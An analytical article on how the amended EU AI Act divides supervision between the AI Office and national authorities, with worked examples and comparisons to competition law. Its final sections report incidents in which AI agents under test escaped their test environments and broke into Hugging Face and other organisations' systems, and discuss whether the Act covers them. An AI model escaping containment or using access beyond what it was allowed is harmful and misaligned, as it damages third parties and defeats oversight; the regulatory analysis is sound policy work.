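The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had made both the system and its underlying model. The amended Article 75 makes that power exclusive and extends it to more systems. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The new division of work has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

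The AI Office alone supervises two kinds of AI system. The first is systems whose provider also made the underlying model, or belongs to the same "undertaking" (roughly, the same corporate group) as the model's provider. The second is systems in very large online platforms or search engines, regardless of who made the model. For example, if a designated search engine adds a chatbot that runs on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the chatbot.

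The four exceptions for national authorities apply only to the first group. They cover systems related to products with their own EU safety laws (such as medical devices), systems for critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

The exception for police forces, border authorities and banks matters only if the body that provides the system, or another part of the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. Very few police forces train such models. If OpenAI sold the police a system of its own for assessing evidence, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI as the provider. A national authority would supervise the police force that used the system, because the AI Office's exclusive power covers users only if they belong to the same group as the provider.

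The drafting is also confusing. The exception applies "insofar as" the systems fall under Article 74(6), but that provision covers only financial institutions, so on a literal reading the exception could never apply to the police. A court would more likely apply the condition to financial institutions alone, since otherwise the reference to police and border authorities would have no effect. The lack of exceptions for very large platforms is also odd, because under the wording of Article 75 the AI Office would supervise a tool that counted as a medical device if the tool formed part of such a platform.

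In some ways the AI Office has stronger powers over a chatbot than over the model that runs it. When it investigates a system, its officials can enter the company's offices, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates, and fines of up to 7% of annual turnover for practices that the Act bans. Articles 88 to 94 do not let it enter a model provider's offices. The difference may not matter much for a company such as OpenAI, which provides both. The AI Office may use what it collects in an inspection only "for the purpose of this Regulation", but the same regulation contains the rules on models. Evidence from a case about ChatGPT could therefore probably support a case about the underlying model.

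For now, the AI Office has few rules to enforce against AI systems. It can act on banned practices and on transparency, for example when a chatbot does not make clear that it is a machine. The duties for high-risk systems apply later. Their postponement does not directly affect the Office's powers over models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during the negotiations.

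### How the EU came to centralise more

The European Commission proposed the change in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025. It reported that countries were late in designating their AI authorities and that such delays could raise companies' costs and slow innovation. Centralisation would also require fewer staff. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, the Commission wanted 53 posts for the new work and estimated that the member states would together need 117. The final law adds that one supervisor can apply the AI Act coherently alongside the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission already enforces against the largest platforms.

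The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". Several governments disagreed. *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 30 January that Italy, Germany and others wanted to limit the Commission's new powers, clarify who was responsible for what, and keep sensitive areas for themselves. By 11 February the national delegations had produced 226 pages of comments and amendments on the whole package, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*.

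In a later round of written comments by governments (Council of the EU, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026), Estonia asked why national authorities would be insufficient. It considered the plan to give the AI Office exclusive power "legally questionable" because that power would apply regardless of how risky a system was or whether it crossed a border. Estonia wanted to limit the AI Office to cross-border cases.

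Ireland urged caution about centralising further before anyone had assessed whether the similar division of supervision between the EU and member states under the Digital Services Act worked. It proposed that the AI Office should act on very large platforms only if the platform's home country had not. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its authorities had more to lose from centralisation than most. Its argument still deserves consideration, because the Digital Services Act is the closest recent test of such a division.

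Italy accepted the reasoning behind the revised text but worried about the word "undertaking". If countries read it differently, the AI Office and a national authority could both claim a case, or each could leave it to the other. For example, if a model maker owns 40% of a start-up that sells a recruitment tool built on the maker's model, who supervises the tool depends on whether the two companies form one undertaking. The final Article 75 still does not define the word. Competition law offers some help, because the EU courts have spent decades deciding when several companies form a single economic unit.

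Other countries focused on sensitive uses. The Netherlands wanted its authorities to keep their powers over systems for public benefits, policing, migration and justice. Austria wanted to keep enforcing the outright bans itself. Sweden supported several of the changes, but asked for the right to refuse AI Office requests for help that would seriously disrupt its authority's own work.

These governments got only part of what they wanted. The final text reserves supervision of AI used in the administration of justice for national authorities, but it does the same for policing and migration only where the public authority itself provides the system. It does not reserve supervision of AI used in public benefits, or enforcement of the bans.

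The member states nevertheless agreed in March to keep the AI Office's power exclusive, while the European Parliament wanted to end the exclusivity. According to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), Parliament's version would have let national authorities step in where the AI Office took no action, but it would have required further work to clarify how national action and the AI Office's action related to each other. Time was short because, without a deal, the duties for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August. This may partly explain why governments with doubts about centralisation did not take up Parliament's idea.

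Negotiators reached a deal in May that kept the exclusivity. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June (European Parliament and Council of the EU, final text, 2026). Parliament's vote is weak evidence of support for centralisation, because the same law postponed the high-risk rules and banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

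Under the final law, national authorities cannot step in themselves, but an authority with well-founded reasons to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office must say within four months whether it intends to act and, if not, why. This is much weaker than what Parliament wanted, since the AI Office can refuse and Article 75 gives the authority no way to challenge the refusal. The procedure does at least put a refusal and its reasons on record.

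### The opposite direction from 2004

In 2004 the EU moved competition enforcement from the Commission to national authorities because the Commission's small staff could not keep up with the notifications. The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus have instead moved the supervision of AI toward the Commission, because national governments were slow to set up their authorities.

The supervision of AI models today resembles competition enforcement in 1962 more than in 2004. The EU shared competition enforcement with national authorities only after four decades of decisions and judgments. The rules on frontier models have no such body of decisions yet, so national authorities that enforced them now would each have to interpret them on their own.

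However, the 2004 reform of EU competition law left the Commission and the national authorities with overlapping powers, so either can act if the other does not. The AI Act provides no such backup for models. If the Commission wrongly decides not to act against a provider, the other authorities can only ask it to reconsider. Some information also flows the other way. National competition authorities must send the Commission their draft decisions, whereas under the AI Act, the AI Office must notify the national authority before banning an AI system from that country's market.

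This arrangement largely removes the risk that 27 authorities will reach different conclusions about the same model, but it makes inaction by the Commission more harmful. Parliament's proposal would have reduced the risk from inaction for AI systems, though not for models, but it would have created some overlap. The Commission must report by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 on whether the enforcement structure works and whether the EU needs a separate agency.

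## How national AI authorities are meant to stay consistent

National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build on another company's frontier model. They could disagree about the same product, as competition authorities did about hotel contracts. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU recognised a related risk in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, where they asked authorities to ensure that sectoral and national laws do not lead to "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". But many countries have not yet decided who their authorities will be.

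### Who the authorities are

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify certain systems before sale. A week before the deadline, 13 countries had not announced their choices, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national plans. In France, administrative bodies were reportedly still arguing over who should get which powers. Luxembourg's parliament was still considering its bill, and early elections had delayed Germany.

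The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, counted nine countries that had named both kinds of authority as of 17 June 2026. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither. The count of nine may be too high. It includes Denmark because a Danish law in force since August 2025 names the responsible agencies, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* reported on 6 August 2026 that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The two sources may differ because the law covers only some of the Act's rules.

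Of 19 countries surveyed, only Denmark, Finland and Italy had passed a dedicated AI law by April 2026, and nine more had proposals, according to Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026). The Future of Life Institute also lists legislation in Slovenia. The European Commission can start infringement proceedings against governments that fail to name an authority. The delay does less harm while the duties for high-risk systems are postponed, but the Act's bans and transparency rules already apply.

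Countries have set up their AI authorities in very different ways. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Ireland, one of the first six countries to reach this stage (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies and planned a new office to coordinate them. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Spain created a new agency, and Hungary gave the job to a government minister. Nine of the countries in Cullen International's survey gave powers to their telecoms regulators. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU institutions' own use of AI, and many early commentators took this as a sign that countries should choose data protection authorities too. The EDPS (2026) told members of the European Parliament that governments often chose differently, mainly because the Act covers such a broad market.

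About two-thirds of the countries in the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway spread enforcement of the AI Act over several regulators, and about a quarter concentrate it in one main body, according to the September survey *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026). The categories are loose, since the survey classes the Netherlands as centralised even though a Dutch draft law from April would divide enforcement among ten authorities.

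That survey found 72 bodies in 30 countries. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a far higher figure, plus 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. The higher figure includes existing regulators for 38 categories of product, such as lifts, toys and fertilisers, because any of these products could contain AI. One of these regulators is the Greek recycling agency. Each regulator has power only within its own field, so 2,000 authorities could not all rule on the same chatbot. The figure also does not show that governments set up their AI supervision on time, although CMS concludes that they complied. But many officials with no background in AI will have to interpret the same terms, such as "human oversight", for the products they know. In some cases they can demand source code, though CMS doubts that most of them could interpret it.

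### How one country's restriction can spread

Suppose that in 2028 the Finnish authority suspects that a recruitment tool rejects applicants with foreign names. A small Italian firm sells the tool throughout the EU. The AI Office does not supervise the tool because the firm built it on another company's model. Articles 79 to 81 of the amended Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, set out the next steps.

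The Finnish authority works with the national anti-discrimination body to evaluate the tool against all the Act's requirements. If the tool fails, the authority orders the firm to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Because the problem extends beyond Finland, the authority also tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and ordered. If the firm then corrects the tool everywhere in the EU, as it must, the Finnish authority has settled the matter for all 27 countries.

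If the firm does not comply, Finland provisionally bans or restricts the tool on its market and notifies the Commission and the other countries, setting out the alleged breach and the firm's arguments. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the Finnish measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the tool on their markets too.

If the Italian authority objects, or the Commission thinks that Finland has broken EU law, the Commission must consult the Finnish authority and the firm and decide whether to uphold the ban. It has six months from Finland's notice, so an objection on the last possible day would leave it about three months. If it upholds the ban, every member state must restrict the tool. Otherwise, Finland must lift the ban. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, objections are due within 30 days of the notice and the Commission's decision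 within 60.

Competition law has no comparable procedure. When the Bundeskartellamt prohibited Booking.com's narrow clause, no other country had to follow, and countries remained divided for almost nine years. A similar dispute under the AI Act should be resolved within months, although somebody could still challenge the result in court.

The weak point is that silence counts as agreement. An authority with two officials might fail to object only because neither had time to read the notice. The first country to act could therefore set the rule for the whole EU without anyone else examining its reasoning.

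The maker of a recruitment tool can conclude that the tool is not high-risk, but must still enter it in an EU database. An authority that disagrees can order the maker to meet the high-risk rules, and if the maker refuses, the same process of notices and objections follows. An authority can also order changes to a high-risk system that meets every rule but is still dangerous. The Commission must review that order even if nobody objects, but it has no fixed deadline. For products whose own safety laws already have an equivalent procedure, authorities use that procedure instead.

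### Advice, standards and joint investigations

The Act is also meant to prevent disagreements before anyone restricts a product. The AI Board can issue opinions and recommendations on how to apply the Act, but it cannot overrule an authority. Researchers cited by Marcelin consider its role limited to advice and coordination. The European Commission lists ten meetings between September 2024 and November 2026, about one every three months. The period for objecting to a national ban could pass between two meetings, so authorities are more likely to discuss ongoing cases in the Board's standing sub-group on market surveillance.

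The Board also lets governments see the Commission's work. Its September 2026 meeting covered the Commission's enforcement activities (The Watcher Post, *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity*, 2026). Ireland chaired the November meeting because it held the EU Council's six-month presidency (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). The Board will now elect its chair for a two-year term (Aubard, *AI Act*, 2026). This change should bring more continuity but no new powers.

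Authorities can investigate together when a category of high-risk system presents a serious risk in at least two countries. Any authority or the Commission can propose a joint investigation, and the AI Office helps coordinate it, but participation is voluntary. If Finland and Italy tested the recruitment tool together, they would be less likely to disagree about how it behaves, though they could still disagree about what the law requires. Smaller authorities can also get help from the Act's panel of independent scientists, possibly for a fee, and from EU testing facilities.

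Common standards would probably do more than any meeting to keep authorities consistent. The Commission's guidelines explain how to read parts of the Act. Harmonised standards go further, because the law presumes that a system that meets them complies with the Act. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the updated version of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). If the others are not ready by December 2027, each authority will have to decide for itself how accurate or secure a system must be.

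Each country must also name one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. The original Act hardly defined the role, but under the Digital Omnibus, any national authority that wants the AI Office to examine a system must send its request through the contact point. In spring 2026, the Commission's list of contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those were provisional.

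### The tools side by side

| Purpose | Competition network | National supervision under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Telling others about a case | Before or just after the first formal step | After finding a breach that extends beyond the authority's own country |
| Sharing a draft decision | 30 days before a prohibition or binding commitments | No duty |
| Objecting | Comments do not bind the authority | An objection to a provisional ban or restriction forces the Commission to decide |
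| Commission taking over a case | Possible under Article 11(6) | Not possible |
| Effect of a national decision elsewhere | Other authorities need not follow it | Others must restrict the system too if nobody objects in time |
| Effect of a Commission decision | Authorities and courts may not contradict it in the same case | All countries must follow a restriction that it upholds |
| Discussing cases | Advisory Committee, early warnings | AI Board and its sub-groups |
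| Investigating together | Exchange of evidence, help with inspections | Voluntary joint investigations, with support from the AI Office |

National AI authorities do not have to share draft decisions with anyone. Authorities in other member states learn of a finding after it has been made, and can formally object only once a ban or restriction is in place. This lets an authority act at once against a dangerous product, but the others have no chance to point out a mistake before the firm loses its customers.

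The Commission cannot take over a case under the AI Act, but this matters less than it might seem. When it reviews Finland's ban, it judges the Finnish authority's work and does not have to investigate the Italian firm from the beginning, whereas taking over a competition case would require a full investigation. The Commission could also stay out of the conflict in the hotel-booking case, but under the AI Act a single objection obliges it to decide.

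Competition law bars national authorities from contradicting Commission decisions, but the Commission's decisions under the AI Act have a narrower effect. If the Commission rejects Finland's ban on a recruitment tool, Finland must withdraw the ban, but the Act does not expressly stop Sweden from banning the same tool for a different reason. A decision about one tool also does not bind an authority examining a competitor's tool with the same fault.

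### When an authority does nothing

The safeguard procedure starts only when an authority restricts a system. If the Italian authority had examined the recruitment tool first and found nothing wrong, it would have had no measure to notify, and nobody could have objected. The Act allows review of one kind of lenient decision, in which an authority lets a high-risk system onto its market before the usual assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. Other countries and the Commission then have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have the permission withdrawn.

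When one national authority fails to act on a product sold in many countries, the main remedy is that another can. Suppose a faulty tool is on sale in all 27 countries and each authority has a 10% chance of catching the fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. If only nine countries have a working authority, the chance falls to 61%. In practice, authorities will tend to miss the same faults, so the real figures would be lower.

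The same arithmetic explains why the Act concentrates on reviewing restrictions. If each authority had a 1% chance of wrongly restricting a sound product, the chance that at least one of the 27 would do so would be about 24%. Without review, that one mistake could close the whole EU market.

None of this helps when a product is used in only one country. If a government buys a custom-made tool for deciding who gets welfare benefits, no foreign authority has the tool on its market. The national authority would have to act against its own government. The Commission could not take over the case and could only bring infringement proceedings against the country.

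The Commission may at least learn of serious incidents on which a national authority takes no action. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened, normally within 15 days, or within ten if somebody has died. The authority must immediately pass the report on to the Commission, whether or not it has acted. Competition authorities have no similar duty to tell the Commission about suspected infringements that they don't pursue. The incident-reporting rule depends on providers reporting honestly, and it is better suited to a sudden failure than to a tool that wrongly rejects people for years without anyone noticing.

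### What companies can choose

Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate before they go on sale. These are mainly systems that identify or categorise people by their faces or other biometric data, and AI in products such as medical devices whose own laws require outside certification. Most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including recruitment and credit-scoring tools, don't need a certificate because their makers can assess the systems themselves. A company that does need one can generally choose which notified body issues it. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, and their clients pay them.

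The history of medical device certification gives reason for concern. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while it held a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that the rules of the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, although they had to respond to signs of a problem. The case is better evidence of weak checking than of forum shopping. Clearer evidence of forum shopping came in 2012, when reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* approached several notified bodies about a fictitious hip implant and found some that seemed willing to certify it. The EU has since tightened its medical device rules, so the risk is probably lower today than these cases suggest.

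The AI Act makes this kind of shopping harder. A notified body must tell other notified bodies when it refuses or withdraws a certificate, so a company cannot easily hide a rejection. Before a new body starts work, other countries and the Commission have between two weeks and two months to object. If a body proves incompetent and its own country does nothing, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the body's status. The Commission has no such power over a market surveillance authority. For systems under the AI Office, the Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body, which appears to prevent companies such as OpenAI from choosing their own assessor.

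Companies also have some choice over where they test. By August 2027, every country must have access to a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a firm develops a system under an authority's guidance. Sandboxes are open to any provider that meets the criteria, and participation has the same legal effect across the EU. A firm that follows the guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, and authorities in other countries must take its exit report "positively into account". A generous report from one country could therefore help the firm in the other 26, though they could still restrict the product. The Commission has to write common rules for sandboxes, which should reduce the differences between them.

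Companies have more room to pick a favourable authority when they test on real users outside a sandbox. The company submits its plan to the authority in the country where it wants to run the test. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to test in the country whose authority is slowest to answer.

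The location of a company's headquarters matters much less than it does in data protection, because the AI Act has no one-stop shop for systems. Finland can act against the Italian firm's tool because the tool is on sale in Finland. Moving to a country with a lenient authority would not protect the firm from authorities in the other 26 member states. Its choice of model could matter more, because if it replaced the outside company's model with one made by its own corporate group, supervision of the tool would generally pass from the national authorities to the AI Office.

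## Gaps between EU and national supervision of one model

When a product runs on another company's frontier model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the product, so a fault in the model concerns both. Suppose an American company's model runs in four products in September 2028, when the duties for all high-risk systems will apply. The company offers its own chatbot, a German bank has built a credit-scoring tool, a Dutch start-up has built a medical device that suggests drug doses, and the Belgian police have built a tool for assessing evidence. Under the amended Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, each product has a different supervisor.

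| Product | Supervisor | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The company's chatbot | AI Office | Article 75(1), because the same company made the model and the system |
| The bank's credit-scoring tool | Germany's financial supervisor | Article 74(6) |
| The start-up's medical device | The Dutch authority for medical devices | Article 74(3) |
| The police evidence tool | Belgium's data protection authority, or a body with similar independence | Article 74(8) |

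Germany and the Netherlands may choose other authorities for banks and devices, provided those authorities coordinate with the usual ones. In all four cases, the Commission supervises the model itself under Article 88.

Suppose the model sometimes invents figures when it reads a document that mixes alphabets. The chatbot gives people wrong sums, and the bank's tool underrates applicants with Greek or Bulgarian payslips. The medical device misreads a laboratory report from Athens, and the police tool gets the dates in a translated statement wrong. The flaw is in the model's trained parameters, which only the American company can change.

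### Who learns of the flaw

The American company must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, under a provision quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a flaw is not yet an incident, so the company may have nothing to report if its engineers discover the flaw before anyone is harmed.

The makers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to report deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, as well as irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This duty does not apply to an ordinary chatbot, which is not a high-risk system. When the AI Office receives a report about a high-risk system that it supervises, it must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative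 is based. If that country is Ireland, the German, Dutch and Belgian authorities do not automatically receive the information.

Banks and makers of medical devices report less under the AI Act than other firms. If financial law already requires equivalent reports, the Act requires a bank to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance gives the example of credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Under the draft, only significant, large-scale interference with these rights counts. A bank would not have to report refusing one Greek applicant, but it would probably have to report refusing a thousand.

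Under the AI Act, the start-up also reports only breaches of fundamental rights. If its device causes an overdose, it reports the injury under medical device law. National authorities must pass incident reports on to the Commission, but this duty may not cover injuries reported under medical device law. The AI Office could therefore hear about the German loans but not the Dutch overdose.

The police tool is the hardest for authorities to inspect. When a police force is the provider of a system, the technical documentation stays on the force's premises, and only officials with security clearance may read it. Authorities do not exchange sensitive operational data from police work. The Belgian authority could tell the AI Office that the tool had invented dates, but it might not be able to share the case in which this happened.

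Someone would still have to notice that a lending complaint in Germany and a misread laboratory report in the Netherlands have the same cause. The AI Office is best placed to do this if it receives the reports.

### Thirty days for information about the model

The German supervisor can demand the bank's documentation and data sets and, if tests are not enough, the tool's source code. These would show what instructions the bank gave the model and any filters the bank had added, but not how the American company trained or tested the model, because the bank does not know.

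Article 75(3) is meant to solve this problem. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

Several conditions weaken this right. The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain the information itself. The AI Office decides what is relevant, and may have to get the information from the American company before passing it on. If the German, Dutch and Belgian authorities each asked about the same flaw, Article 75(3) would not require the AI Office to show one authority what it told another. Competition authorities, by contrast, can send each other evidence directly.

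The deadlines are also poorly coordinated. Suppose the bank realises on 1 September that its tool is turning down people with Greek payslips. It must report this by 16 September, and the supervisor must take appropriate measures within seven days, by 23 September. If the supervisor asks the AI Office about the model that day, the answer is due on 23 October. If the supervisor then orders the bank to correct the tool, the bank has at most 15 working days, until 13 November. The process could take more than ten weeks, even if everyone met their deadlines and there were no delays between steps.

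The supervisor can act much earlier than that by ordering the bank to stop using the tool. But it would not know then whether the fault was in the model or in the bank's own components, so it could not tell whether other banks had the same problem.

### Who can order a repair

Only the Commission can order the American company to change the model, and it may lack grounds to do so. It can order a company to comply with its duties or to reduce a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks. However, a systemic risk must stem specifically from a model's high-impact capabilities, and it is hard to count an inability to read mixed alphabets as a capability. If the company has tested the model properly and described its known limitations to the firms that build on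 it, it may not have broken any rule.

In that case, the national authorities can only order workarounds. The bank could send documents in mixed alphabets to a human, the start-up could switch to another model, and the police could stop using their tool. Each authority might choose a different remedy, and the model would stay unchanged for everyone else who builds on it.

The chatbot probably has the most users of the four products, but it faces the fewest rules. Because the chatbot is not high-risk, the AI Office can enforce little more against it than transparency duties and the bans, neither of which requires its sums to be correct. The AI Office must answer a national authority's requests about the chatbot within four months, but this deadline doesn't cover requests about the model itself.

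The American company would probably repair the model long before anyone ordered it to, because its customers would complain. The repair would protect people quickly, but it could also destroy evidence. The bank must tell the authorities before it changes its tool in a way that could affect later inquiries into the cause. The American company has no such duty regarding the bank's tool. It can update the model on its own servers overnight, and the supervisor might then be unable to reproduce the fault.

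### Modified models and agents built by others

The start-up may have trained the model further on medical records. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A start-up that used 10²¹ FLOP would need about 33,000 times as much to reach it.

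Very few firms will therefore become providers of frontier models in this way. This spares small companies a heavy burden, but the computing power used to change a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is, since a little further training can undo the model's safeguards. The start-up remains responsible for its device, and the Dutch authority can enforce that responsibility. But the American company assessed the version it released, and the start-up does not have to assess the modified model.

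If a firm that sold a recruitment tool did cross the threshold, it would be the provider of both the system and the model, so supervision of the tool would probably pass from the national authority to the AI Office. Products with their own safety laws are an exception, so the Dutch authority would still supervise the start-up's medical device, while the AI Office would supervise the start-up as a model provider.

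A firm can also take on new duties without changing the model. If a bank clerk uses the ordinary chatbot to rank loan applicants, the bank may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The AI Office still supervises the American company behind the chatbot, while the financial supervisor oversees the bank. The Act requires national authorities to work with the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose system of this kind breaks the rules, but does not specify which authority leads.

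AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision, make responsibility harder to trace. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. It also argues that agents widen the existing information gaps between the model's maker, the product's maker and the user, and that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention. The argument rests on legal analysis because there is hardly any enforcement to study yet.

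Suppose a French start-up sells an agent that reads a company's email and pays its invoices, and a flaw makes it pay invented amounts. If the agent is not high-risk, the AI Act does not require the start-up to report the incident. Nor can the French authority use Article 75(3), which covers only investigations of high-risk systems. If the agent switches between two companies' models, the fault could lie in either model or in how the agent combines them. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance on incidents makes little allowance for this because it assumes that a single agent fails on a single occasion.

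### When a tool serves national security

If the Belgian police gave their tool to an intelligence service that used it only for national security, the AI Act would no longer apply to that use, because Article 2(3) excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) says the article contains a "double blind spot".

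The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If detectives used the same tool to investigate ordinary burglaries, the data protection authority would still supervise that use. The exclusion for particular uses also covers only AI systems, not models, so the AI Office would still supervise the American company. But the intelligence service might not tell the AI Office about the flaw, since the Act does not require the service to report what it finds. If the flaw let outsiders manipulate the model, the service might even have a reason to keep it secret.

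### The first enforcement test

The first real test of these rules came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests.

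*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. In September, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before the Hugging Face incident (Reuters, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv added that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

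The AI Office therefore relied on the company to decide what was worth reporting. The Commission has created confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). These could reveal incidents that a company does not disclose, but only if someone is willing to risk reporting them.

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It then sent formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these covered outside evaluation, monitoring after release, and security, including whether companies test their models in environments the models cannot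 escape. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies provided voluntarily were insufficient.

Stanciuc reports that in early December the Commission had not yet opened the formal investigations it was preparing, and that the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. More than four months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, a short time compared with a competition case, but by then Google had disclosed that one of its Gemini models had also entered three companies' systems during a test. The AI Office alone was in charge, so the delay did not come from disagreement between EU and national authorities.

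### Does the research exemption cover the incidents?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models from the Act until companies place them on the market or put them into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he considered it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. In an interview for Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), the researcher Gianmarco Gori points out that the Act is a product law built around the moment of sale. He thinks experts have yet to agree on what the AI Office can do about a model before its release.

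A Commission official told Euronews that it would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission's position makes sense as policy but has little support in the Act's wording, since the exemption in Article 2(8) depends on when a company tests a model, not on whom the test harms. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses this term for planned tests outside the laboratory, and an escape is not a planned test.

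The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI was not testing it before release, so the exemption should not cover Sol's part in the incident. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a new agent, which was a separate system not yet on the market. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act, but future incidents may not be.

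The Commission also told Soares that a provider's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so it is unclear who would owe these duties for a model that a company never releases.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act applies once a company builds a model into a system and puts that system into service, even if only its own staff use it. It also argues for a narrow reading of the separate exemption for systems made solely for scientific research. However, the Act's definition of "putting into service" covers a company's own use only "in the Union", so the argument may not apply to a company that uses its strongest model only in California.

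The Commission may not have to win the argument about the escape itself, because both companies already sold frontier models in the EU and had to assess and reduce the risks from them. The Commission could investigate whether they should have foreseen that their agents might get out. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies kept their commitments under the code of practice, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes the Commission has the legal powers it needs.

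The Commission's case seems reasonable for models already on sale but weak for models that have never left the company. The weak case may matter more, since a company's most capable model is often one it has not released.

Even if the Commission wins, its strongest remedy, restricting a model, may not fit the problem. Pandit notes that the company can then say it has fixed the fault or moved on to another model. He suggests that regulators could require limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems, which would deal with the test environment directly.

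### What national bodies could do instead

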